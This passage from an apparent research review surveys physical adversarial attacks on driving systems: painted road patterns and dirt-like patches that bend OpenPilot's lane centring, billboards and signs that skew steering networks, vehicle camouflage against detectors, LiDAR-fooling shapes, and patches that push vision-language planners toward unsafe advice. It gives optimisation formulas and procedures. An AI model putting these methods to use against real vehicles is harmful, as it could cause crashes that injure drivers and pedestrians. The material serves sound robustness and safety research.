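Shape is harder because the mask is constant almost everywhere and changes abruptly at the edge, so the program compares two nearby shapes. For example, if a rectangle is 42 canvas pixels wide and the nearest permitted grid values are 40 and 45, the program composites the frame with both widths and treats the real frame as a mixture of 60% of the narrow version and 40% of the wide one. A pixel near the edge may have a brightness of 120 in the narrow version, where it shows road, and 40 in the wide one,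 where it shows paint. If g(n) is 0.01, the loss changes by 0.01 × (40 − 120) = −0.8 over five canvas pixels of width, or −0.16 per canvas pixel. Based on this image pixel alone, the program should widen the rectangle.

Five rectangles together have 20 shape parameters, so each frame needs 40 extra composites. This is feasible because the network processes only the frame with the current values, and the extra composites are used only to calculate brightness differences. The program takes 250 steps from each of four random starting patterns.

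### Recording drives that are slightly off course

If the pattern works, the car leaves the recorded path, and the recorded frames no longer match what its camera would capture. A pattern optimised only on the normal drive might start a swerve that the network then corrects.

Yang and colleagues recorded three drives on the unpainted road. The network steered as usual in one, and they added random deviations to its steering in the other two, only to the left in one and only to the right in the other. To find a pattern that makes the car swerve left, the program uses the normal drive and the drive with deviations to the left, so the pattern also has to push the car left when it is already too far left. The program finds a pattern for a right swerve in the same way, then keeps whichever of the two changes the steering more. The three drives needed 61 runs, of which 36 were for the geometry,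 22 for the colour and 3 for the clean frames.

With five rectangles, using the nudged drives raised the average infraction penalty from 4.17 to 6.65, but raised the deviation from the normal path only from 1.23 to 1.33. Seven recorded drives did no better than three. Bayesian optimisation reached a penalty of 4.73, which is higher than the 4.17 reached with gradients from the normal drive alone.

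Keeping left and right apart also helped in most cases. Optimising on all three drives together gave a penalty of 5.39 instead of 6.35 with four rectangles, and 6.54 instead of 6.65 with five. This is likely because a drive nudged to the right adds little useful information to a search for a swerve to the left.

### The comparison in CARLA

The composited frames were used only in the search. For the final test, CARLA rendered the patterns on the road and the car drove over them, so compositing errors could weaken a pattern but couldn't inflate its score. All figures in the table are averages over the 40 scenarios (16 straight stretches, 12 left turns and 12 right turns).

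| Rectangles | Deviation, Bayesian | Deviation, compositing | Penalty, Bayesian | Penalty, compositing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 4.73 | 6.65 |

Compositing took up to 2.5 hours per scenario, including calibration, compared with 7 to 25 hours for Bayesian optimisation. With one coloured rectangle, compositing matched or exceeded the deviation from Bayesian optimisation in only 45% of scenarios, but it compared more favourably as the number of rectangles grew. Bayesian optimisation gained hardly anything from more complex patterns, probably because 1,000 drives cover very little of a 35-parameter search space.

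The biggest improvement was on straight roads, where the penalty with five rectangles rose from 1.69 to 4.86, compared with a rise from 7.92 to 9.04 on right turns. A tester who used only Bayesian optimisation would have concluded that this network was fairly safe on straight roads.

But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to Bayesian optimisation. Yang and colleagues used the same score for it as for their own method, the sum of signed steering differences. On a simulated drive, this is essentially the sum of steering angles, which Boloor and colleagues had found much weaker than the sum of absolute differences. The signs matter less in recorded frames, because the recorded car never swerves and recovers in response to the paint.

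Other traffic accounts for part of the penalties. Without cars and pedestrians, the average penalties for five rectangles were 4.55 for compositing and 3.35 for Bayesian optimisation. The main comparison doesn't include runs with traffic but no paint, so it doesn't show how often the network hits other road users anyway.

The researchers designed all patterns for a clear noon and then tested them in other conditions. With five rectangles, the penalty for the compositing patterns fell from 6.65 to 5.87 under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset. The fixed colour formula can't be the main cause, because the patterns from Bayesian optimisation never depended on it and their penalty fell by an even larger proportion at sunset, from 4.73 to 2.67. Patterns from both methods evidently rely on how the paint looks in a particular light.

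### Where compositing stops working

A homography holds only for a flat surface. On a hill or a speed bump, the composited paint would slide across the road as the camera approached. The blending formula also applies the pattern to anything between the camera and the road, so a car standing on the pattern would appear painted. A single colour formula can't reproduce a tree's shadow on part of a rectangle, or wet paint that shines only from certain angles. These errors make the search less effective, but a final drive in the simulator still gives a valid result for that simulator.

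The target was also easy to attack because it was an old network that set the steering angle directly from one camera's images, without the kind of controller and GPS-based rules that defeated the steering patches of Wong and colleagues. Nobody painted the rectangles on a real road, so the results don't show whether they would still mislead the network when filmed by a real camera.

### The Dirty Road study

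Sato and colleagues handled the car's changing position differently. They attacked the lane-centring system of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance product that owners can install in many ordinary cars. Besides the motorway limit of 73.5 centimetres within 2.5 seconds, they set a limit of 28.5 centimetres in the same time for narrower local roads.

Yang and colleagues recorded a few nudged drives in advance. Sato and colleagues needed only one normal recording, because they generated the views from the displaced car during the search. For each frame, their program

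1. converts the recorded image into a top view and inserts the patch;
2. calculates, from the steering chosen on the previous frame, how far the car has moved from its recorded position;
3. shifts and rotates the top view by that amount and converts it back to the camera's perspective;
4. passes the result to the lane-centring system, which chooses the next steering angle.

The second step uses a bicycle model, the same kind of motion equations as in NeuroNCAP and KING. Shifting the image leaves gaps at its edges, but the lane detector uses only a region near the centre. That region is still complete when the car is one metre off its recorded path and has turned by 10°. Like Yang and colleagues' homography, the conversion assumes a flat road, so it distorts upright objects such as barriers.

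Their substitute loss uses the desired path, a curve midway between the two detected lane lines. With ρ(d) as the sideways position of this curve at distance d ahead, the search minimises

loss = −Σ ρ′(d) + λ × (size of the visible change),

where the sum runs over all points on the curve and all frames, and ρ′ is the slope towards the side the tester has chosen. If the curve moves 10 centimetres to the left for every metre ahead, its slope is 0.1 at each point, and a controller that follows it steers left. Sato and colleagues call this "lane bending". They limited the patch to grey tones that resembled dirt, kept the original lane lines visible and made them the brightest marks on the road. A human driver could therefore still see the correct lane, so a departure is a genuine error by the lane detector.

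The main experiment used 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half from motorways and half from local roads. Each clip was tested with one attack to the left and one to the right, giving 80 scenarios. The patches succeeded in 97.5–100% of them, depending on λ, and took about 0.9 seconds on average. These results are less independent than Yang and colleagues' results in CARLA, because the same method generated the frames for both the search and the test, so an error in that method could have helped the patch in both. Sato and colleagues partly addressed this by adding position errors during the test. At least 95% of the attacks still succeeded when the car was on average one metre from its expected position.

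For comparison, Sato and colleagues also optimised patches on a single frame with expectation over transformation, which averages the effect over many sampled viewing conditions. With patches 36 metres long, this simpler method succeeded in 50% of scenarios and the full method in 100%. With 12-metre patches, the rates were 0% and 66%. They attribute the difference to the motion model. That probably explains part of it, but the full method also optimised the patch over the whole approach, while the simpler one used altered versions of one frame. Yang and colleagues' experiment with one and three recorded drives is a better test of whether a search should allow for the car's drift, because both versions covered the whole approach.

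Sato and colleagues then tested three parts of the attack separately:

- **Printing and camera.** They printed a road and a patch at a scale of 1:12 and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera device. The system chose a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°. Without the patch, it steered 0.9° to the right. Under 12 lighting conditions, from the equivalent of sunset to an overcast midday, the angle stayed between 20° and 24° to the left.
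- **Driving in closed loop.** In the simulator LGSVL, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions, with ten runs from each. The patch here was 70 metres long, about twice the greatest length in the main experiment.
- **A real car's safety functions.** They fed a recorded sequence of false lane detections into a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at 45 km/h. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, and in none of ten runs without the false detections. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never activated.

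These tests cover most of the steps between a printed patch and a crash, but no real car drove over a patch. The miniature test used a stationary camera, and the Camry test used no physical patch. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this gap and attribute it to safety concerns and the lack of a private test track.

The researchers also tried five simple defences that alter the image before the network processes it, such as compression and blurring. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time at settings that did not impair normal driving.

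### What later work made of the study

In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) used the same frame generation to compare four lane detectors. The standard benchmark counts a point on a lane line as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true position. By this measure, white-box patches reduced the detectors' accuracy from 72–94% to 36–58%. But the detector that was most robust on the benchmark was the least robust when its output steered a simulated car. The two results can disagree partly because the benchmark counts lines shifted sideways but parallel to the real ones as errors, although the car can still follow them safely. Sato and Chen also found that the simulated car sometimes strayed more than 73.5 centimetres from the human's path without any attack, and they attributed some of these cases to inaccuracies in the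 motion model.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied whether something else in the car would prevent the crash. They ran a newer version of OpenPilot in the simulator MetaDrive and altered the predicted curvature of the path by 3%, an effect they based on the Dirty Road results, rather than rendering a patch. Without any intervention, all runs ended in a lane departure or a side collision. A simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds prevented 48% of these accidents, and one who reacted in one second prevented 77.5%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the reaction time that Sato and colleagues built into their definition of success. However, the experiment assumes that a patch would still mislead the newer driving model, which nobody tested.

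Emergency braking prevented 41% of the accidents in this simulation when it had its own sensor, but it had done nothing in the Camry. Much of the difference comes from the scenarios. Chen and colleagues always placed another vehicle ahead, and the brakes activated because the ego vehicle was closing in on it. The Camry had an empty lane ahead and boxes to the side.

Information from other sensors may protect better. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) averaged the false lane lines from 40 Dirty Road attacks and fed them to a system that also determines its position from several other sensors. The car never touched a lane line. However, the patches were designed against a different system, and a patch designed against the combined system might work better. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*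 (2021) also used the Dirty Road patch, to test a defence that responds to the network's own uncertainty.

Some studies found that much simpler changes to the road can mislead OpenPilot. *LanEvil* (2024) connected OpenPilot to CARLA and adopted the 28.5-centimetre limit for local roads. Road damage pushed the car past that limit within 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), researchers moved an OpenPilot device along a miniature road, where it mistook strips of light between shadows for lane markings. Neither experiment used a patch computed from the network's gradients, so resisting the Dirty Road patch would not by itself make a lane detector reliable.

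Research beyond lane centring also adopted the idea of updating the car's position during the search. In *DeepManeuver*, von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) argue that a pattern loses its effect as the vehicle's position and speed change. Their program therefore alternates between adjusting the pattern and simulating the vehicle's physics. This requires more simulation than Yang and colleagues' three recorded drives but keeps the search closer to the path the car would really take.

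## Designing patterns and objects that work from many viewpoints

Yang et al. and Sato et al. each designed a pattern for one approach along one stretch of road. Signs, billboards and other vehicles come into view at many distances and angles. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether one pattern could mislead a model from most of those viewpoints.

### The stop-sign dispute

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that a moving camera defeats adversarial signs. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign, and altered each crop by three methods so that YOLO, a widely used object detector, would miss it. They printed the altered and unaltered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, roughly equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

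With the most effective method, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs from 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the alteration had almost no effect. When Lu and colleagues aimed one of the methods at a sign classifier instead of YOLO, it worked better at the longer distance. The detection rate for altered signs was 70% of the rate for unaltered signs at 0.5 metres, but only 23% at 1.5 metres. They attribute this to the coarser shapes in those patterns, which remain visible from further away.

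Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO rarely made a mistake, and in one drive it reported a sports ball in two frames. They concluded that a simple majority vote over recent frames would protect a car. But they had optimised each pattern for a single view, so the experiment could only show that such patterns fail when the view changes. They also conceded that their loss function wasted some of the optimisation on parts of YOLO's output unrelated to the stop sign.

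Two groups soon designed patterns to work from many viewpoints. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle from most directions. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues made stickers and posters that caused a sign classifier to misclassify stop signs from a range of distances and angles. Their method is now known as RP2.

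Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, replied by running two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the RP2 experiment. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The RP2 classifier had received a close crop of the sign, resized to 32 by 32 pixels. This removes most of the effect of distance, because a sign 30 metres away fills the image just as one at 10 metres does. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its box seldom fits exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly.

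This was a fair criticism of the RP2 evidence, but it didn't show that detectors are safe. The stickers were designed to fool a classifier, so Lu and colleagues had tested only whether they also worked on two other networks. *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that Eykholt and colleagues later extended their attack to YOLO. Athalye and colleagues' turtle doesn't show whether detectors can be fooled, because they also used a classifier.

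### Optimising for the average view

Athalye and colleagues called their method expectation over transformation. It chooses the altered pattern x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T.

Here x is the original pattern, and t is a transformation that turns a pattern into a camera image, for instance by rotating or shrinking it or changing the light. T is the range of transformations the tester expects, together with their probabilities. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer y. The function d measures the visible difference between the altered and original objects in the image, λ sets how much that difference counts, and E is the average over T.

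This average can't be calculated exactly, so the program estimates it from samples. In the experiments with three-dimensional objects, each step used 40 views, at least 8 of them new. For a fixed view, every image pixel is a weighted sum of pattern pixels plus a constant, as in Yang and colleagues' compositing formula. The renderer supplies the weights, and the program uses them to pass the gradient from the image back to the pattern.

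For the printed turtle, T also included camera noise, changes in lighting and errors in the printer's colours. Athalye and colleagues photographed the turtle from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier identified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In simulation, 200 such textures on ten kinds of object produced the intended label 83.4% of the time on average, though the success rate varied widely.

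A pattern with a better average loss across views can have a lower success rate. Suppose that only two views matter, a sign at 10 metres and at 30 metres, and that the loss is the detector's confidence in the sign, so a lower loss means a stronger attack. Pattern A has a loss of 0.1 at 10 metres and 0.9 at 30 metres, which averages 0.5. Pattern B has a loss of 0.4 at both distances, so minimising the average loss selects B. But if the detector reports a sign whenever its confidence exceeds 0.3, A hides the sign at 10 metres and B never hides it.

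The choice of T also affects the result. If 80% of the sampled views are from 10 metres, A's average falls to 0.26 and the method selects A. Sampling distances evenly may produce a different pattern from sampling them as often as they occur in a real drive.

Distance also limits what a pattern can contain. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide has an image

1,000 × 0.75 / distance

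pixels wide, which is 75 pixels at 10 metres and 25 at 30 metres. A printed stripe one centimetre wide covers one pixel at 10 metres and a third of a pixel at 30 metres, where it blends into its neighbours. If the detector first shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide image to 448 pixels, the sign is only about 17 pixels wide at 10 metres and 6 at 30 metres. A pattern that has to work at both distances needs coarse shapes, and fine detail can help only during the last part of the approach. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 20 metres between these two points in 1.4 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 43 frames in that time.

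Athalye and colleagues found that making a pattern work under a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger visible change. A pattern that only has to withstand rotation by up to 30° can be fainter than one that must also work when the object moves and changes size.

### Colours a printer can produce, and smooth shapes

An optimiser may choose colours that exist on a screen but that no printer can reproduce. Testers discourage this with a non-printability score, which Zhou and colleagues define for a pixel of colour c as

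NPS(c) = Π |c − p|, over all printable colours p.

Each pixel's score is the product of its distances from the printable colours. The score is zero if the pixel matches any of those colours and usually small if it is close to one. The program adds up the scores of all pixels and includes the sum in the loss, which pushes pixels towards colours the printer can produce. For example, if a printer could produce only two shades of grey, with brightnesses of 0.1 and 0.9, a pixel at 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and one at 0.85 would score 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375.

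The usual penalty for roughness is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, a black-and-white checkerboard has a total variation of 112, because all 112 pairs of neighbours differ by 1. A patch with one black half and one white half has a total variation of 8. Both patches contain equal amounts of black and white, but slight blur or a greater distance turns the checkerboard grey and leaves the two halves recognisable.

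With weights α and β, the program then minimises

average attack loss over the sampled views + α × NPS + β × total variation.

The two penalties keep the search away from patterns that work only on a screen, but they don't make a pattern more misleading. Yuan and Zhang found that sampling varied views widened the range of conditions in which a patch worked, while the penalties mainly affected printability and smoothness. A high β can even weaken a pattern by removing detail that a nearby camera would have recorded.

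A printable colour may still look different in the camera image. Athalye and colleagues accounted for this by varying the colours at random during optimisation. Zhou and colleagues measured the change on site by filming a billboard of one known colour. If pure yellow (255, 255, 0) appears as (200, 200, 0), their program corrects for the 55 units missing from both the red and green channels. Random variation needs no site visit, but the pattern then has to work under many colour errors that will never occur at the site.

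### One billboard for a whole drive-by

DeepBillboard replaces random transformations with recordings of cars driving past the actual billboard. Its targets are networks that calculate a steering angle from one camera image. It looks for a single change Δ to the billboard that minimises

−Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), Aᵢ),

where xᵢ is a recorded frame, pᵢ projects the change into that frame, f is the steering network, Aᵢ is its correct angle, and L is the steering error. Zhou and colleagues call this joint optimisation, because each change to the billboard affects every frame. The program

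1. calculates, for each frame in a small batch, how every pixel affects the steering error;
2. keeps only the k most influential pixels within the billboard and maps them back to the printed image;
3. resolves conflicts where several frames call for different values of the same printed pixel, for example by taking the strongest request or the sum;
4. inserts the revised billboard into the frames and keeps it if the total error has grown, or occasionally even if it hasn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

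The limit k keeps the frames from overwriting one another's pixels. Without it, frames taken near the billboard, where it looks large, could determine the whole pattern.

For the physical test, the researchers recorded three drives past a billboard about 1.8 by 1.2 metres in size, one down the middle of the road and one on either side. They then printed one pattern for steering left and another for steering right, drove past each at 32 km/h, and ran the steering network on the videos afterwards.

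| Weather | Intended direction | Average error expected | Average error when printed | Frames with an error above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
| Sunny | right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk | left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk | right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy | left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy | right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 26% |

The paper summarises these results as an average error of 4.86° to 26.44°, the range across the six tests. The printed patterns produced between 32% and 77% of the error predicted from the recordings. Zhou and colleagues describe the printed result as only slightly weaker in many cases, which is too generous.

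The 19.8° threshold is based on a calculation that a steering error of this size would move the car one metre sideways in a third of a second. The calculation assumes that the car immediately travels in the direction of the steering angle. Under the motion equations used by NeuroNCAP, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles would move about 0.6 metres sideways in that time if its front wheels were turned by 19.8°. If the angle refers to the steering wheel, which typically turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, the car would move about 4 centimetres. A human was driving throughout, so the test cannot show whether the network would have corrected its course.

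Before printing anything, the researchers tested four networks on existing recordings, with very different results. Dave_V3, a variant of NVIDIA's Dave steering network, had average errors as low as 0.44° in some scenes. Its developers had trained it on images cropped to the road surface, so a billboard would have little effect on its steering. The paper also credits dropout, which switches off random units, but this explanation is less convincing because dropout normally operates only during training.

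### A sign that passes for ordinary advertising

DeepBillboard's patterns are conspicuous splashes of colour. *PhysGAN*, by Kong, Guo and colleagues, aims instead for a sign that drivers would take for the original advertisement. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces the altered sign, and the discriminator learns to tell it from the original.

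The generator receives features from a slice of 20 consecutive video frames, which the target steering model's own image layers extract. The program maps the generated sign into every frame and runs the steering model. It trains the generator on the discriminator's verdict plus λ times an attack loss,

β · exp(−e/β),

where e is the steering error and β a constant. The attack loss falls as the error grows, but with diminishing returns. Once e reaches 3β, a further increase lowers the loss only 5% as fast as at the start, so the discriminator's verdict has more influence on the next change.

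Kong and colleagues altered advertisements for Apple and McDonald's, printed them and filmed them from a car. Over the 20 frames they list, the steering error of a Dave-2 network averaged 7.2° with the altered Apple sign and 4.8° with the altered McDonald's sign. The paper's introduction gives an average of up to 19.17°, but this is the largest error in a single frame, the last before the car passed the McDonald's sign. In the first nine frames with that sign, the error never exceeded 2.5°.

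On printed signs, PhysGAN caused root-mean-square steering errors of 8.6–10.0° across three steering models, compared with 4.8–5.7° for RP2. Kong and colleagues had adapted RP2 from classification to steering and used it as a single-scene method, so much of PhysGAN's advantage may come from optimising over the car's whole approach to the sign. A simple gradient method that altered the sign for only the middle frame was far weaker still. On recorded drives with Dave-2, it caused a mean squared error of 3–16 square degrees per scene, compared with 67–150 for PhysGAN, although a stronger single-frame method might have narrowed that gap.

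The PhysGAN paper also used a human driver, who drove at 8 km/h and turned the wheel according to the calculated steering errors. With the PhysGAN sign, the car reached the kerb after 10 seconds. It strayed at most 1.09 metres from the correct path with the RP2 sign and 0.47 metres with the original sign.

In principle, requiring a natural appearance can only weaken the best possible attack, since it removes patterns from the permitted set S. How much it weakens the attack depends on how many strong patterns remain. Sato and colleagues' dirt-like grey road patches still succeeded in nearly every scenario. PhysGAN's average errors of 4.8° and 7.2° are near the bottom of DeepBillboard's range, which suggests that the requirement weakens billboard attacks more. But the two studies used different networks, signs and distances, so this is weak evidence. To measure the effect properly, researchers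 would need to change only λ, keeping the sign, model and route fixed, and also ask people whether they notice anything odd. Kong and colleagues call their signs visually indistinguishable from the originals and illustrate this with pictures.

### Painting a whole vehicle

A flat pattern on the back of a van can't be seen from the front. To mislead a detector from every side, a tester has to design a texture for the van's whole body, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes their work as perhaps the first to put an adversarial texture on a complex three-dimensional shape.

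*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang et al., 2026) traces how methods for designing adversarial vehicle textures developed. Early researchers could not calculate gradients through the renderer, so they trained a second network to imitate it or searched for textures with a genetic algorithm. Most later methods use a differentiable renderer. They place a virtual camera near the car, render the textured body and paste it over a background. They then run the detector and pass the gradient back through the detector and renderer to each point on the texture. Some methods add a loss term to make the texture less noticeable to people, and others simulate changes in weather.

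Lou and colleagues criticise most of this work for relying on simulated cars and streets, mainly from CARLA, with crude lighting. They also criticise it for optimising for the average view, which leaves particular views where the attack fails. They mapped these failures for three earlier methods and found them at similar camera angles in all three, which they attribute to the car's shape and to the parts that the texture doesn't cover.

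### R-PGA

R-PGA reconstructs the real car from photographs with Gaussian splatting, the method HUGSIM uses for streets. Ordinary splatting lets the colour of each blob vary with the viewing direction. An optimiser could exploit this by making the same patch of paint red from the left and green from the right, which no sticker can reproduce. Lou and colleagues therefore give each blob one fixed surface colour, a roughness, a metallic quality and a facing direction. The attack may change only the surface colour.

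A lighting model then calculates what the camera records. For a matt surface, the recorded brightness is roughly the surface colour multiplied by the incoming light, so grey paint with a value of 0.5 appears as 0.5 in full light and as 0.1 in light one fifth as strong. The program can therefore test the same paint at noon and at dusk. Reconstructing the background in this way failed because too few photographs covered its edges, so a separate network adjusts the photographed background to match the new light. Lou and colleagues trained that network on 21,600 image pairs from CARLA, a simulator they criticise, so their method still partly depends on it.

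To deal with the difficult views, the program divides all combinations of distance, angle and lighting into bins and keeps a difficulty score s for each. Whenever it samples a bin, it updates the score and the chance of sampling that bin again:

new s = 0.5 × old s + 0.5 × current loss,  chance ∝ exp(s/τ), with τ = 1.

All scores start at 10. If a bin's first visit gives a loss of 0.5, its score drops to 5.25, and each unvisited bin is then more than 100 times as likely to be chosen. The program therefore covers the whole range early and later returns more often to bins where the attack keeps failing.

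The effect shows in a variation on the earlier example. If pattern A's loss at 30 metres improves from 0.9 to 0.65, its average is 0.375, and ordinary averaging now prefers it to B, even though it remains weak at 30 metres. Lou and colleagues prove that, if the scores equal the current losses, their sampling minimises

τ · log Σ exp(loss/τ)

instead of the average. This gives 1.11 for A and 1.09 for B, so B wins again, if only just.

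The paper overstates the result when it says that this guarantees uniform robustness. The quantity can exceed the worst loss by as much as τ times the natural logarithm of the number of bins. With 1,000 bins and a τ of 1, the gap can reach 6.9, while a detector's confidence in one object cannot exceed 1. If each loss is one such confidence, the program eventually samples the hardest view at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest, which is a useful but mild correction to plain averaging.

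The main digital test used 4,320 CARLA images of each painted car, covering six kinds of weather, four distances and 180 directions. To keep the comparison fair, Lou and colleagues also built their reconstruction from CARLA images, so this test doesn't show whether real photographs help. They designed the textures against the detector YOLOv3. Across YOLOv3 and five other detectors, the mean average precision score fell from 0.613 without camouflage to 0.068 with R-PGA, compared with 0.133 for the best earlier method. The score fell much less for two larger and newer models, from 0.899 to 0.742 for DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 for GLIP.

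Each part of the method contributed. The average score rose from 0.068 to 0.126 without the relightable blobs, to 0.107 without the repainted background, and to 0.097 without the extra sampling of difficult views.

For the physical test, the researchers printed the textures as stickers and put them on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5. They took about 1,200 photographs per method from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision for R-PGA and five earlier methods, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

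| Camouflage | CARLA images | Printed on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.346 | 0.833 |
| GRAC | 0.152 | 0.627 |
| GCAC | 0.121 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 0.345 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.328 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.284 |

R-PGA came first both in CARLA and with printed textures on a model car, but its lead was smaller on the model car. The paper reports a physical lead of 0.061 over RAUCA-E2E. ACTIVE did better than RAUCA-E2E in that test, so R-PGA's lead over the best rival was only 0.044. ACTIVE had ranked behind three of the other earlier methods in CARLA, so the simulated ranking predicted the physical ranking poorly.

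The model car test also gives little support to the claim that relighting makes an attack steadier. R-PGA's score ranged from 0.185 in normal light to 0.364 in low light, while ACTIVE's varied slightly less, from 0.243 to 0.396. The viewpoints are another limitation, because the camera looked down on the model at 30° and 60°. A camera behind a windscreen sees a car 10 metres ahead almost level, so these photographs are closer to the view from a bridge or a drone than from a following car.

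### Shapes that a LiDAR detector misses

Paint changes what a camera records but has little effect on the distances LiDAR measures. An attack that alters the scene to fool LiDAR therefore has to change an object's shape. Khan and colleagues list traffic cones, cargo on a car's roof and 3D-printed geometric shapes among the objects researchers have used.

The optimisation resembles that of a texture, with the corners of a triangular mesh in place of colours. Suppose a laser beam leaves the sensor at position o in direction d and hits a triangle with a corner at v and a perpendicular n. The measured distance is

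r = n·(v − o) / (n·d).

r changes smoothly as a corner moves, so the program can calculate how each corner affects the LiDAR detector's confidence. It averages this effect over many distances and angles, as in expectation over transformation, and penalises jagged or oversized shapes.

The formula fails when a beam slips off one triangle and hits another, because the distance then jumps. Many detectors also sort the points into grid cells, which causes another jump when a point crosses a cell boundary. At these jumps, the tester has to use a smooth substitute or estimate the effect by trial and error.

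LiDAR also loses detail with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.2° apart, an object 0.75 metres wide receives about 21 points per row at 10 metres and 7 at 30 metres. A dent a few centimetres wide may fall between two beams, just as a thin stripe disappears between camera pixels.

### Why combining sensors was expected to help

Many vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines cameras with LiDAR or radar. It is an appealing defence because a texture that hides a car from the camera doesn't change the car's shape, so the LiDAR should still detect it.

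Whether adding LiDAR protects against a pattern that fools the camera depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose a pattern makes the camera miss a car in 50% of frames, while the LiDAR misses it in 2%, and the errors are independent. A system that accepts a detection from either sensor misses the car in 1% of frames. A system that requires detections from both misses it in 51%, slightly more often than the camera alone. Requiring both helps against phantom objects, because a false detection from one sensor isn't enough, so a designer has to trade missed objects against false detections.

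The calculation also assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent, but an attacker can make them correlated by designing one object to fool both. The program renders the same mesh as a camera image and as LiDAR points, then adds the two detectors' losses, so each corner of the mesh moves according to the sum of two gradients. These can conflict. If the camera gradient would move a corner outwards by 3 millimetres and the LiDAR gradient would move it inwards by 2, the corner moves outwards by 1. The attacker can also change the object's colour, which can reduce the camera detector's confidence with little effect on the LiDAR.

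Some systems combine raw sensor data or early features instead of finished detections. One network then learns how much weight to give each sensor, and the attacker needs gradients through that network too.

Khan and colleagues found only 7 studies of attacks on sensor fusion among the 48 they reviewed, and several of those manipulated a single sensor. They cite one study in which adversarial objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at once and got past the system's redundancy checks. In another, the attack on the LiDAR stayed consistent with the camera images. These results show that fusion alone is not a sufficient defence. They don't show how often a vehicle with fused sensors would fail, and only 15 of the 48 studies included any real-world testing. Khan and colleagues also point out that researchers often recommend fusion without testing it against the attack they describe.

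Their simulation represented a laser attack on both sensors by inserting a picture of a real object into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. They reported that the fused system detected an object that wasn't there. This result adds less than it appears to, because a system that receives a convincing picture and matching points has good reason to report an object. The simulation also changes sensor data directly, so it provides no evidence about objects that someone could build. A more informative test would show one physical object to camera-only, LiDAR-only and combined versions of the same system, and measure how often each version misses it.

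## Testing planners that use language or score candidate paths

Detectors and steering networks produce numbers that change smoothly, such as a confidence score or a steering angle. A vision-language planner may return only a sentence, such as "The driver should slow down for the pedestrian." Other planners choose one path from a fixed list, and a small change to the image usually doesn't change the choice. For both kinds of planner, the tester has to define a loss that shows whether an attack is getting closer to success.

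### Comparing sentences

Fernandez and colleagues compare the planner's sentence with a target sentence. For a scene with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, they chose "The driver should accelerate and continue forward because the road is clear". The text encoder of CLIP, a model that links images and text, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. The loss is

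loss = 1 − (e · t) / (|e| |t|),

where e is the embedding of the planner's sentence and t that of the target. The fraction is the cosine similarity. If a patch raises it from 0.6 to 0.7, the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.3, even if the planner still recommends braking. The search can therefore make progress before the advice changes.

The final test counts a frame as a success only if the planner recommends the unsafe action, because the loss can be low even when the advice is safe. For example, an encoder may place "The driver should brake because the road is not clear" close to the opposite advice, since the two sentences share most of their words.

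### Estimating a gradient from paired trials

Fernandez and colleagues assumed black-box access and used natural evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from pairs of random trials. In each round, the program

1. draws N random patterns ε, each the size of the patch;
2. adds a faint copy of each pattern to the current patch θ and queries the planner, then subtracts the same copy and queries it again;
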